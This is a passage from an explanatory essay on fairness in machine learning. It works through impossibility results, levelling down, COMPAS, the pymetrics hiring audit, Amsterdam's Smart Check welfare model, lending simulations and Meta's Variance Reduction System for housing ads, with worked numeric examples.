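Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to the way many methods distribute those mistakes. They find that many fairness measures lead to levelling down, which means reaching equality by making a better-off group worse off while no group gains. They attribute this to measuring fairness only as a gap between groups, so that any way of closing the gap counts as success. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default" and argue that it defeats the field's purpose of improving outcomes for disadvantaged groups. They accept that levelling down might sometimes be justified, but find that researchers don't take the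 measurements needed to justify it.

A medical example shows the problem clearly, because both kinds of mistake harm the patient. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto et al., 2021), a paper by a team at Facebook, gives the example of a hypothetical doctor who considers an untreated cancer four times as bad as needless chemotherapy, and so treats every patient whose risk is above 20%. In the paper's figures, this misses 2 of 9 cancers among women (22%) and 3 of 7 among men (43%). The doctor could nearly equalise these rates by no longer treating women with a 25% risk. That would spare six women needless chemotherapy but leave two more cancers untreated, so women would be worse off by the doctor's own standard, and men would gain nothing. Treating more men would not help either, since five men would have needless chemotherapy for each additional cancer treated.

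Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose starting from the harms people suffer rather than from the gap. One way to do this is to set a minimum standard for each group. The welfare office could require a false positive rate of at most 12% in each district, without requiring equal rates. It would raise the northern threshold as before but leave the southern one alone. Needless checks would fall from 102 to 51 in the north and stay at 19 in the south. Compared with equal rates, this would spare 38 southern applicants a needless check but miss two more errors.

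Engineers can impose such a limit with the same tools, since the method by Agarwal and colleagues accepts a ceiling on a group's rate as well as a limit on the gap. Levelling down therefore results from the choice of constraint, and constrained training can avoid it. However, someone must decide where to set a minimum standard, and the northern improvement still leads to 17 more missed errors. If the scores are too poor to meet the standard without unacceptable trade-offs, only a better model or a different use of the model will help.

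### Treating a symptom

Bakalar and colleagues object more broadly to adding constraints because they regard measured unfairness as a symptom of deeper problems, such as too little training data, missing or badly measured features, or the wrong target. A constraint fixes none of these. If engineers build one in from the start, the unfairness never shows up in their measurements, so nobody investigates the cause.

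They also think error rates can be misleading. On a social network, a group's false positive rate for harassment depends partly on how many obviously harmless messages its members post, such as birthday greetings. If the network equalised false negative rates across groups, bullies could lower their group's rate by posting a lot of abuse that the system easily catches. The system would then have to become more lenient towards the rest of their posts.

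Instead, Bakalar and colleagues ask what a threshold implies about the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms. Someone who flags cases with a probability as low as t treats a missed case as at least (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. When the welfare office equalised its false positive rates, it began to flag southern files with a 5% chance of an error, which makes sense only if a missed error there is at least 19 times as bad as a needless check. In the north it stopped flagging files with a 25% chance, which implies that a missed error there is at most 3 times as bad. Few managers would defend that difference if it were stated openly. But the argument assumes the scores are equally trustworthy in both districts. If the northern records show more errors because the office searched harder there, a northern score of 25% may correspond to a much lower real risk, and a higher northern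 threshold could be reasonable.

The office may not be able to tell from the statistics alone which situation it is in. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases with identical data on scores, outcomes and groups. In one, the most accurate score penalises people for something like the language they speak at home, which matters only because it indicates their group. In the other, the most accurate score uses income, which directly affects whether people repay. Many people would judge the two cases differently, but no test based only on scores, outcomes and groups can distinguish them.

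### When the cause is out of reach

When engineers know that their data are faulty but can't replace them, a fairness constraint may help correct for the fault. Blum and Stangl proved that, under certain conditions, training on biased data with an equalized odds constraint can recover the best model for the unbiased population.

Suppose the office has randomly lost most of its southern files that contained errors. An ordinary model trained on the remaining files may stop flagging southern applicants because so few of their files contain errors. But the surviving files with errors are a fair sample of the lost ones, so the loss doesn't change the share of southern errors that any given model catches. A model that doesn't flag southern applicants therefore still has a low true positive rate for them, and the constraint rules it out. The best model had equal rates before the loss and still has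 them, so the constraint still allows it.

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested this on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. A fifth of the people belonged to a minority, and the researchers deleted varying shares of its positive cases. Averaged over all levels of deletion, the constrained model agreed with the best possible model on 98% of new cases when trained on 30,000 examples, 94% with 3,000, and 84% with 300. With 3,000 examples, the ordinary model did better than the constrained one when the researchers deleted a fifth or less of the minority's positive cases. The minority fared worst with small samples. With 300 examples and 90% of the minority's positive cases deleted, the constrained model classified only about 64% of minority members correctly.

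The theorem also requires both groups to have the same true base rate. When Akpinar and colleagues made the base rates differ, the best model no longer satisfied equalized odds, so the constrained model moved away from it. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to many other kinds of data and model, provided that the most accurate model is itself fair and the bias stays within certain limits. A constraint can therefore compensate for a known fault of the right kind, but an office that doesn't know why its districts differ can't be sure that it will.

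These results complicate the common view that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, criticise this view more generally. Researchers usually measure accuracy against recorded labels. Cooper and Abrams argue that when those labels reflect discrimination, as when lenders marked reliable Black borrowers as likely defaulters, researchers are trading fairness against past unfairness. They add that people speak of the "cost of fairness" but rarely of the cost of accuracy, which makes it seem that only fairness needs justifying.

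They also question collecting more information about disadvantaged groups to improve predictions about them, a popular way to escape the trade-off. Many of these groups already live under more surveillance than others, and this remedy adds to it while leaving privileged groups alone.

The criticism is strongest when the label records someone's judgement, such as an investigator's finding or a past loan decision. A fall in accuracy is a real loss when the label is correct, as it is when a website records who clicked a button.

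### A vendor that corrected its models

The hiring company pymetrics is a rare public example of these methods in use. Job applicants played up to 16 online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, planning ability and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who played like the employees. The company said it tried to remove bias from every model. An outside study funded by pymetrics found that all seven models it examined had been trained with a constraint against adverse impact.

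American regulators suspect adverse impact when one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. The company's published figures, which pooled all applications, showed no sign of adverse impact. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained data on about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, and they also found no sign of it when they pooled the applications. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

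They then analysed each position separately, as American guidelines require for employers. After correcting for the large number of tests, they found that 10.62% of the positions they could assess had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.32% on Asian applicants. The affected positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black people and 14.74% of those from Asian people. If Black and Asian applicants for those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have passed. Pooling the positions hides such differences because a high rate in one job can offset a low rate in another. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses but still has equal totals for men and women.

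Bana told HR Dive that the result was a surprise, because pymetrics had seemed "an example of best practice". The study doesn't establish why the corrections fell short. Real applicants may have differed from the people whose data pymetrics used to tune the models, and a constraint that holds in one population may fail in another. The corrections may also have worked better for some groups than for others, since only 1.75% of positions had an adverse impact on women. The true number of affected positions may be higher for every group, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race and the researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 who did.

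*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found a similar pattern for gender. Men and women did equally well overall, but there were substantial differences across stages of the process, sectors and salary levels, and these differences changed over time.

Equal group rates would also leave some individuals rejected everywhere they apply. Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% were not recommended for any of them, more than chance would predict. The company reused each person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect applications to several employers. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected every time to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

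The researchers also could not tell whether the models selected people who would do the job well, because the models were trained to find people who resembled current staff. If an employer had chosen those staff badly, a model with equal pass rates for every group would still pick more people like them.

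## Does removing one bias create another?

When engineers close a gap between groups, a new gap can appear on another measure, between other groups, or later. Some of these new gaps are mathematically unavoidable. Others appear because the people or the circumstances have changed since the correction.

### The COMPAS dispute

American courts have used COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, to score defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the two years after they were scored. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) found that the predictions were right about equally often for white defendants (59%) and Black defendants (63%), but the kinds of mistake differed. Among people who did not reoffend,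 45% of Black defendants had scored above the low-risk range, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low-risk score.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of racial bias. Its main defence was predictive parity. About six in ten defendants with higher scores went on to reoffend, whether they were Black or white, so a judge could read a high score the same way for both.

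ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures were both correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that Northpointe's kind of fairness made ProPublica's kind impossible in this population. She also estimated how the unequal errors could affect sentences. If a high-risk label added 12 months to a sentence, the gap of 22 percentage points among people who would not have reoffended would mean that Black defendants in that group served an average of 2.6 months more than white ones. Differences in criminal history do not fully explain the gap, because the odds of a wrong high-risk label were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

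### Why the measures conflict

Take a group in which a share p has the predicted trait. If a model misses a share FNR of these people, it correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flags that are correct (one minus the false discovery rate). Each correct flag then comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, and multiplying the two expressions gives the share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags. The false positive rate counts only people without the trait, who make up 1 − p of the group, so the last step is to divide by 1 − p:

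FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the imaginary welfare office receives 1,000 applications from each of its two districts. Errors are twice as common in the north, but the model works equally well in both districts, in the sense that half of its flags are correct and it misses 40% of errors in each.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 200 | 100 |
| Errors caught (FNR = 40%) | 120 | 60 |
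| Needless checks (PPV = 50%) | 120 | 60 |
| Applications without errors | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6.7% |

An applicant whose papers are in order is more than twice as likely to face a needless check in the north.

The office can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up one of the other equalities. To keep half of all flags correct, it would have to cut needless checks in the north from 120 to 53, and it would then catch only 53 of the 200 northern errors. Or it could deliberately make worse decisions in the south, raising needless checks there from 60 to 135 without catching more errors. Only 31% of southern flags would then be correct. A better model for the north might catch the same 120 errors with 53 needless checks. That would be an improvement, but 69% of northern flags would then be correct, compared with 50% of southern ones.

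The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, because every term in the equation can then be the same for both districts. It also disappears if the model never wrongly flags anyone, because the false positive rate is then zero in both districts.

Neither condition held for COMPAS. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If 59% of high-risk labels had been correct in both groups, and COMPAS had missed 48% of reoffenders in both, the false positive rates would still have been 38% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. If both groups had instead had white defendants' actual error rates, 70% of high-risk labels would have been correct for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. White defendants could then have complained that a high-risk label was less likely to be correct for them but counted just as much against them.

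Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any threshold. They ask for calibration, which means that of the people with a score of 30%, 30% have the trait, in each group. They also ask that people with the trait have the same average score in both groups, m₁, and that people without it have the same average score in both groups, m₀. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, which rearranges to

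p × (1 − m₁) = (1 − p) × m₀

If this holds for two different values of p, then m₁ must be 1 and m₀ must be 0, so the scores are perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the result applies to human decision-makers as much as to software.

These results apply to the target as recorded. COMPAS's developers and critics both used recorded reoffending, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch reoffenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates may differ more than the true ones, in which case part of the conflict comes from the records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing mistake had raised the two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but hardly affects the false positive and false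 negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### How close to equal is possible?

Few organisations need exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the theorem has discouraged people from trying to satisfy several measures at once, when small differences would often be acceptable. The welfare office, for example, could keep all three gaps below five percentage points:

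| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 115 of 200 | 62 of 100 |
| Needless checks | 95 | 62 |
| False negative rate | 42.5% | 38% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 54.8% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 11.9% | 6.9% |

Bell and colleagues tested the idea on five real datasets, covering exams, loans, diabetes and American census surveys. For each of 32 combinations of a prediction task and a way of grouping people, they looked for a set of people whom a model could select while keeping all three measures nearly equal. They found such a set for 29 of the 32. Sets were easier to find when base rates were close to 50%. Suitable sets existed for predicting long journeys to work, even though the base rates for different racial groups were up to 21 percentage points apart. None existed for predicting results in a German exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9%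 for urban ones.

This evidence has two weaknesses. The search used the true outcomes, which a real model would not know, so it proves only that suitable selections exist. A margin in percentage points can also hide a large relative difference when the rates are low. In the table above, error-free applicants in the north are still 1.7 times as likely to be checked.

Some researchers avoid part of the conflict by treating scores and decisions separately. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who keep the scores calibrated and require equal error rates only of the decisions based on them, which is possible under certain conditions. But when base rates differ, a flag will still be more reliable for one group than for the other.

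Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, calculate how much inequality a useful model must allow. If it has equal error rates in both groups, the shares of people flagged must differ by

|p₁ − p₂| × |TPR − FPR|

where TPR is the true positive rate. Suppose the welfare office's model catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of error-free applicants in each district. With base rates of 20% and 10%, it must flag 20% of applications in the north and 15% in the south. A gap of five points may be tolerable. But 60% of the northern flags would be correct and only 40% of the southern ones, so the same model could look nearly fair or very unfair depending on which measure the office published.

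Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that passing a finite list of such tests cannot establish that a model is fair, because if the two groups' data differ at all, some further test will detect the difference. But many differences between groups harm nobody. On the COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure once the model passed the two most informative tests.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

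Amsterdam tried to remove bias from a welfare model, and the bias came back in another form. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to decide which benefit applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit people's homes, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

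The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, age and nationality, and also details such as postcodes that might reveal a person's background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

For its test of fairness, the city chose the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in their group. (The false positive rate divides by only those who have done nothing wrong.) Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

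| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often.

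We can calculate from the table that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were labelled as worth investigating. With those base rates, even a model with the same false discovery rate and the same share of missed errors in both groups would have a false positive share 27% higher for non-Dutch applicants. The actual difference was 29%. We would therefore expect a gap of about this size from any model that was equally reliable for both groups, if the labels were correct. If investigators had judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, the base rates would be biased.

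The city then reweighted the training files by Western and non-Western nationality. The two groups' false positive shares became almost equal, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown. This is expected, because a model generally has to flag only the clearer cases to wrongly flag fewer people in a group with more recorded errors. Flags in that group were already more reliable, so flagging only the clearer cases widens the gap.

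The correction also affected people whom the city had not considered. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the gap widened after the reweighting. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of subgroups such as migrant women. For example, a model could wrongly flag 10 of 100 native women, 30 of 100 native men, 30 of 100 migrant women and 10 of 100 migrant men. It would wrongly flag 40 women and 40 men, and 40 natives and 40 migrants, so it would pass tests for equal treatment by sex and by migrant status, even though it wrongly flagged migrant women three times as often as native women.

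Members of the Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients, persuaded the city to drop some features, including age, but in March 2022 they called for an end to the whole experiment. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate.

The city ran a live pilot in 2023 on nearly 1,600 applications. (Lighthouse Reports dates it to June to August, and the city's *Researchworthiness* page in the national Algorithm Register to April to July.) Smart Check now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than the city had intended, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors. In November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project, which had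 cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own tests had found that they were biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, criticised the decision for this reason. Applicants were no longer exposed to the model's mistakes, but they were still exposed to those of the caseworkers, which the city had not systematically tried to correct.

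### What the theorem explains about Amsterdam

The incompatibility results explain why equalising the false positive share widened the gap in false discovery rates. They do not explain why the gap in the false positive share itself reversed direction in the pilot, because a conflict between different measures cannot cause a reversal on a single measure.

The model's training data may not have represented the people it was used on. More than half of the training files were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city had therefore trained the model mostly on people already under suspicion, then used it on every new applicant. If nationality and errors were related differently among ordinary applicants, a correction based on the old files could easily have gone too far.

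The labels are another possible cause. City staff admitted that judging whether a case deserved investigation was partly subjective. A flag counts as wrong when an investigator decides it was unwarranted, so a change in investigators' judgement could alter the measured bias even if the model behaved as before.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain why the model flagged so many people. Raising it would have been easy and might also have changed the gaps between groups, but Lighthouse Reports finds the reversal harder to explain than the excess flags.

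Chance may have contributed too. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of men and 18.3% of women, a relative difference of 22%. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least this large would appear in about one pilot in thirteen. Project manager Paul de Koning wanted another 12 months to test and refine the model. That might have distinguished between some of these explanations, although any further mistakes would have harmed real applicants.

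Reducing bias on one definition does not always increase it on another, as Lighthouse Reports claims when it compares the whole problem to a game of whack-a-mole. When base rates differ, the theorem prevents all of the gaps from reaching zero together, but they can still shrink together. Suppose a software fault in the northern district of the imaginary office means that the model catches only 100 of 200 errors there and causes 180 needless checks. Repairing the fault raises the errors caught to 120 and reduces the needless checks to 120, matching the earlier example, while the south stays the same.

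| Gap between districts, in percentage points | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 15.8 | 8.3 |
| False negative rate | 10 | 0 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14.3 | 0 |

All three gaps shrink, and nobody in the south loses anything. A trade-off is unavoidable only when no such improvements are left, and Amsterdam's experience does not show that Smart Check had run out of them.

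### When the harm comes later

A correction can also succeed when an organisation introduces it and do harm afterwards. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study this with a model of bank lending. A borrower who repays gains points on their credit score, and one who defaults loses points. In the simulations, repayment adds 75 points and default costs 150. If ρ is the probability that someone will repay, the expected change in their score is

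75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

A loan benefits the borrower on average when ρ, the probability of repayment, is above about 67%. If a default costs the bank four times as much as a repaid loan earns, the bank makes money on average only when ρ is above 80%. Borrowers between 67% and 80% would therefore benefit on average from a loan that the bank does not want to make.

Suppose a small group has 100 applicants. Of these, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 30% chance. The bank approves the safest applicants first.

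| Share approved | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 points |
| 40% | +12 points |
| 60% | −4.5 points |

A bank that maximises profit approves 20% of the smaller group. A rule that pushed it to 40% would help the group. But if the bank has to approve the same share of every group, that share depends on its other applicants. Suppose it also has 900 applicants from a larger group, 60% of whom have a 90% chance of repaying. Its most profitable common rate is then 60%, because it would give up more profit by turning away good customers in the larger group than it loses in the smaller one. The approval rates are now equal, but the smaller group's average credit score falls, which will make it harder for its members to borrow next time.

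Liu and colleagues found the same effect when they ran their model on American credit score data. In one simulation, requiring equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay, changed Black borrowers' scores about as much as ordinary profit maximisation.

The model covers only one round of lending and measures well-being by credit scores alone, so it leaves out whatever good the loan does, such as paying for a car that someone needs to get to work. It also assumes at first that the bank knows each person's chance of repaying. When Liu and colleagues let the bank underestimate those chances, fairness rules helped in a wider range of cases, because the extra loans went to people who were more likely to repay than the bank estimated.

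People may also change their behaviour in response to a rule, which can make a conflict easier to resolve. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* describes a model by Jung and colleagues (2020) in which people's decisions to commit a crime depend partly on how it would affect their chance of punishment. Their incentive to obey the law depends on the difference between a guilty person's chance of punishment and an innocent person's. If the evidence is equally informative about both groups, the same threshold for a guilty verdict maximises that difference in each. The rule that minimises crime therefore has equal error rates across the groups, even if one commits more crime. Its guilty verdicts would still be less reliable in the group with fewer offenders.

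## Who pays when an advertising system is corrected?

Some corrections cost money, and the people who pay may not belong to any of the groups the engineers were comparing. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to change how it delivers housing ads in the United States. Outside researchers have since measured who sees the ads delivered under the new system and what advertisers pay for them.

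### How a neutral advertisement reaches a skewed audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a picture and text, the people who may see the ad, a budget, and a goal such as views, clicks or sales. Facebook decides which of those people actually see it. Whenever a user is about to reach a space for an ad, the company runs an auction among the ads whose audience includes that user. The winner is the ad with the highest total value:

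total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Facebook usually also sets the bid, within the advertiser's budget. An employer may want to tell everyone in a city about a vacancy, but if it chooses clicks as the goal, the system optimizes for clicks.

Suppose the bid for a job ad is $2 per click, its quality score is worth 1 cent, and the strongest rival ad is worth 6 cents for every user. If the model predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click, the job ad is worth 7 cents for a man and 5 cents for a woman. It therefore wins only the auctions for men, and its audience is entirely male even though the employer excluded nobody. Real predictions and rivals vary from user to user, so the skew is usually less extreme.

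Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to measure this skew. They advertised eleven kinds of job at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that all the ads faced the same competition. Facebook doesn't report users' race, so the researchers inferred it from location, using North Carolina voter records to build an audience of white voters from one set of areas and Black voters from another. In the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber job ads was 90% male and 72% white, the audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black. Among the housing ads, the Black share of the audience ranged from 51% to more than 72%. These figures come from the researchers' own ads and may not be typical of other ads for the same jobs or homes.

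One cause was price. When Ali and colleagues ran identical ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50, men made up more than 55% of the audience for the lowest-budget campaigns and less than 45% for the highest-budget ones. This is probably because other advertisers bid more for women, so a campaign with a small budget loses more of the auctions to reach them.

The other cause was prediction. The researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square. All American adults were eligible to see the ads, but the audience was 58% men for the "masculine" squares and 44% men for the "feminine" ones. People couldn't tell the squares apart, so Facebook's software must have been classifying the pictures. In another test, the researchers swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six and a half hours. Within an hour,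 the gender makeup of the two audiences had switched, although men and women were clicking at much the same rates as before.

That last result suggests that some of the skew came from poor predictions, which better engineering could correct. But if men really are more likely to click on lumber jobs, even a perfect model will show those jobs mostly to men. The price effect would also remain, because it depends on what other advertisers pay. Ali and colleagues don't object to all skew. They regard a mostly female audience for cosmetics, for example, as legally harmless. But American law prohibits discrimination in the marketing of housing, jobs and credit. For these ads, the researchers suggested remedies including switching off the optimisation, moving the ads to a separate listings service, and constraining the optimisation with a fairness rule.

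### The Variance Reduction System

Meta took the last of these routes after the US government sued it in June 2022 for discriminating in the delivery of housing ads. The two sides settled within a week. According to a U.S. Department of Justice case summary, Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Fair Housing Act then allowed, stopped offering one of its targeting tools for housing ads, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. It later applied the system to job and credit ads voluntarily.

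Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta built it. (One of them, Miranda Bogen, had also worked on the 2019 study.) The system compares two numbers for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ad views, or impressions, that the ad's target audience received from any advertiser in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of this ad's own impressions. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

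variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose women account for 52% of the target audience's impressions, but only 350 of a housing ad's first 1,000 impressions go to women. The eligible ratios are 0.52 for women and 0.48 for men, the delivery ratios are 0.35 and 0.65, and the variance is ½ × (0.17 + 0.17) = 0.17. Meta would have to move 170 impressions from men to women to bring the variance to zero.

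Meta reduces the variance by changing bids. Before an auction, a controller receives a numerical summary of the user and a recent measurement of which groups the ad is under-serving. It doesn't receive the user's gender or race. It then either multiplies the advertiser's bid or leaves it unchanged. Meta trained the controller on past auctions, rewarding it for each impression that went to an under-served group and penalising it for each that went to an over-served one. For race, Meta estimates group totals from surnames and postcodes, and adds random noise to protect privacy.

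In the job example, a multiplier of 1.3 would raise the bid for women to $2.60 and the ad's total value to 6.2 cents, enough to beat the rival. A multiplier of 0.8 for men would also reduce the variance, by lowering the ad's value to 5.8 cents so that it lost those auctions, but women would gain nothing.

The settlement doesn't require every ad to have a low variance. It sets a minimum for coverage, which is the share of housing ads whose variance is at or below 5% or 10%. Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse as the reviewer, with the government's consent, and pays for its work. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions between May and August 2024:

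| Variance | Required share of ads | Achieved share of ads |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every requirement. Guidehouse calculated coverage from totals that Meta supplied, and its results matched Meta's exactly.

### What the requirements leave out

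A company could meet these requirements without telling more people about a home. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the variance counts impressions, not people. If 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women have equal shares of the impressions. If their eligible ratios are also equal, the variance is zero. Impressions are therefore a proxy for access to housing, and Meta trained its controller on them.

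Coverage has a similar flaw because it counts an ad with a thousand impressions the same as one with a million. The settlement lets 19% of the larger ads exceed a racial variance of 10%, and Meta could choose to exempt its biggest campaigns. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect from about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions. The largest 19% of those ads accounted for 79% of all impressions. Imana and colleagues show that the rules permit Meta to exempt the largest ads, but they do not claim that it has done so.

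The baseline is also questionable. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an Upturn explainer based on this research, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that a fairness goal should not depend on past ad delivery. The eligible ratio does, because it reflects who saw ads in the previous month. Ebadolahi adds that the system ignores disability, national origin, and combinations such as race and gender together.

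### What the correction cost

Imana and colleagues also tested the system on live ads. They could switch it on by declaring an ad to be about housing, but leaving a real housing ad undeclared would have broken Meta's rules. They therefore used six other ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They ran each ad in a pair of campaigns, declaring it as housing in only one. They repeated this on three audiences for race and three for gender, which made 36 pairs. Each campaign had $20 to spend over 24 hours and an audience list of 30,000 people, balanced by race and gender. Paired campaigns used separate audiences to avoid bidding against each other, so competition from other advertisers may have differed slightly between them.

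The system reduced racial variance from above 10% in all 18 race tests to below 10% in all 18, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Gender variance needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 gender tests without the system.

Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the corrected ads. This can make the system look somewhat better than it is, because it compares the corrected ads with their own average. But the estimate, 42% Black and 58% white, is close to the 43% and 57% they found when they checked how many people on their lists had matching accounts, so the reduction is probably real.

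The corrected ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per person reached. These are largely the same finding, because every campaign had the same budget. An employer whose $20 would have reached 1,000 people now reaches about 900. If the campaign spends its whole budget either way, Meta earns as much as before, while the employer gets less for the money and about 100 people never see the ad. Guidehouse could not have detected this in its official review, because it receives no information on costs.

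Imana and colleagues then examined which groups lost reach, using the hair product ad, which Facebook would otherwise have shown disproportionately to Black women. Of six pairs, three compared Black and white users and three compared men and women. In four, both groups lost reach, which is levelling down. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of reach and the other did not gain a matching amount. Six small campaigns for one product are too few to show how often this happens to housing ads, but nothing in the settlement prevents it.

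The voluntary version for jobs and credit reduced the skew much less than the housing version. Without the system, 60–65% of the hair product ad's impressions went to Black users. When the researchers declared it as a housing ad, the share fell to 43–44%, close to the baseline. When they declared it as a job or credit ad, the share was still 55–60%, and the variance stayed above the 10% limit for housing. Meta has no legal duty to meet the housing targets for job or credit ads. This test also used only one product.

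### A cheaper correction

To test whether fairness required the extra cost, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. They ran 36 of these comparisons with the same six ads. In the vast majority, splitting the budget reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person.

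A likely reason is that Facebook could still look for the cheapest auctions within each $5 campaign, whereas Meta's system has to win particular auctions by raising the bid. Whatever the reason, much of the cost came from Meta's implementation and wasn't needed to meet the settlement's goal. The comparison was with Meta's system, not with uncorrected delivery, so it doesn't show that fairness is free.

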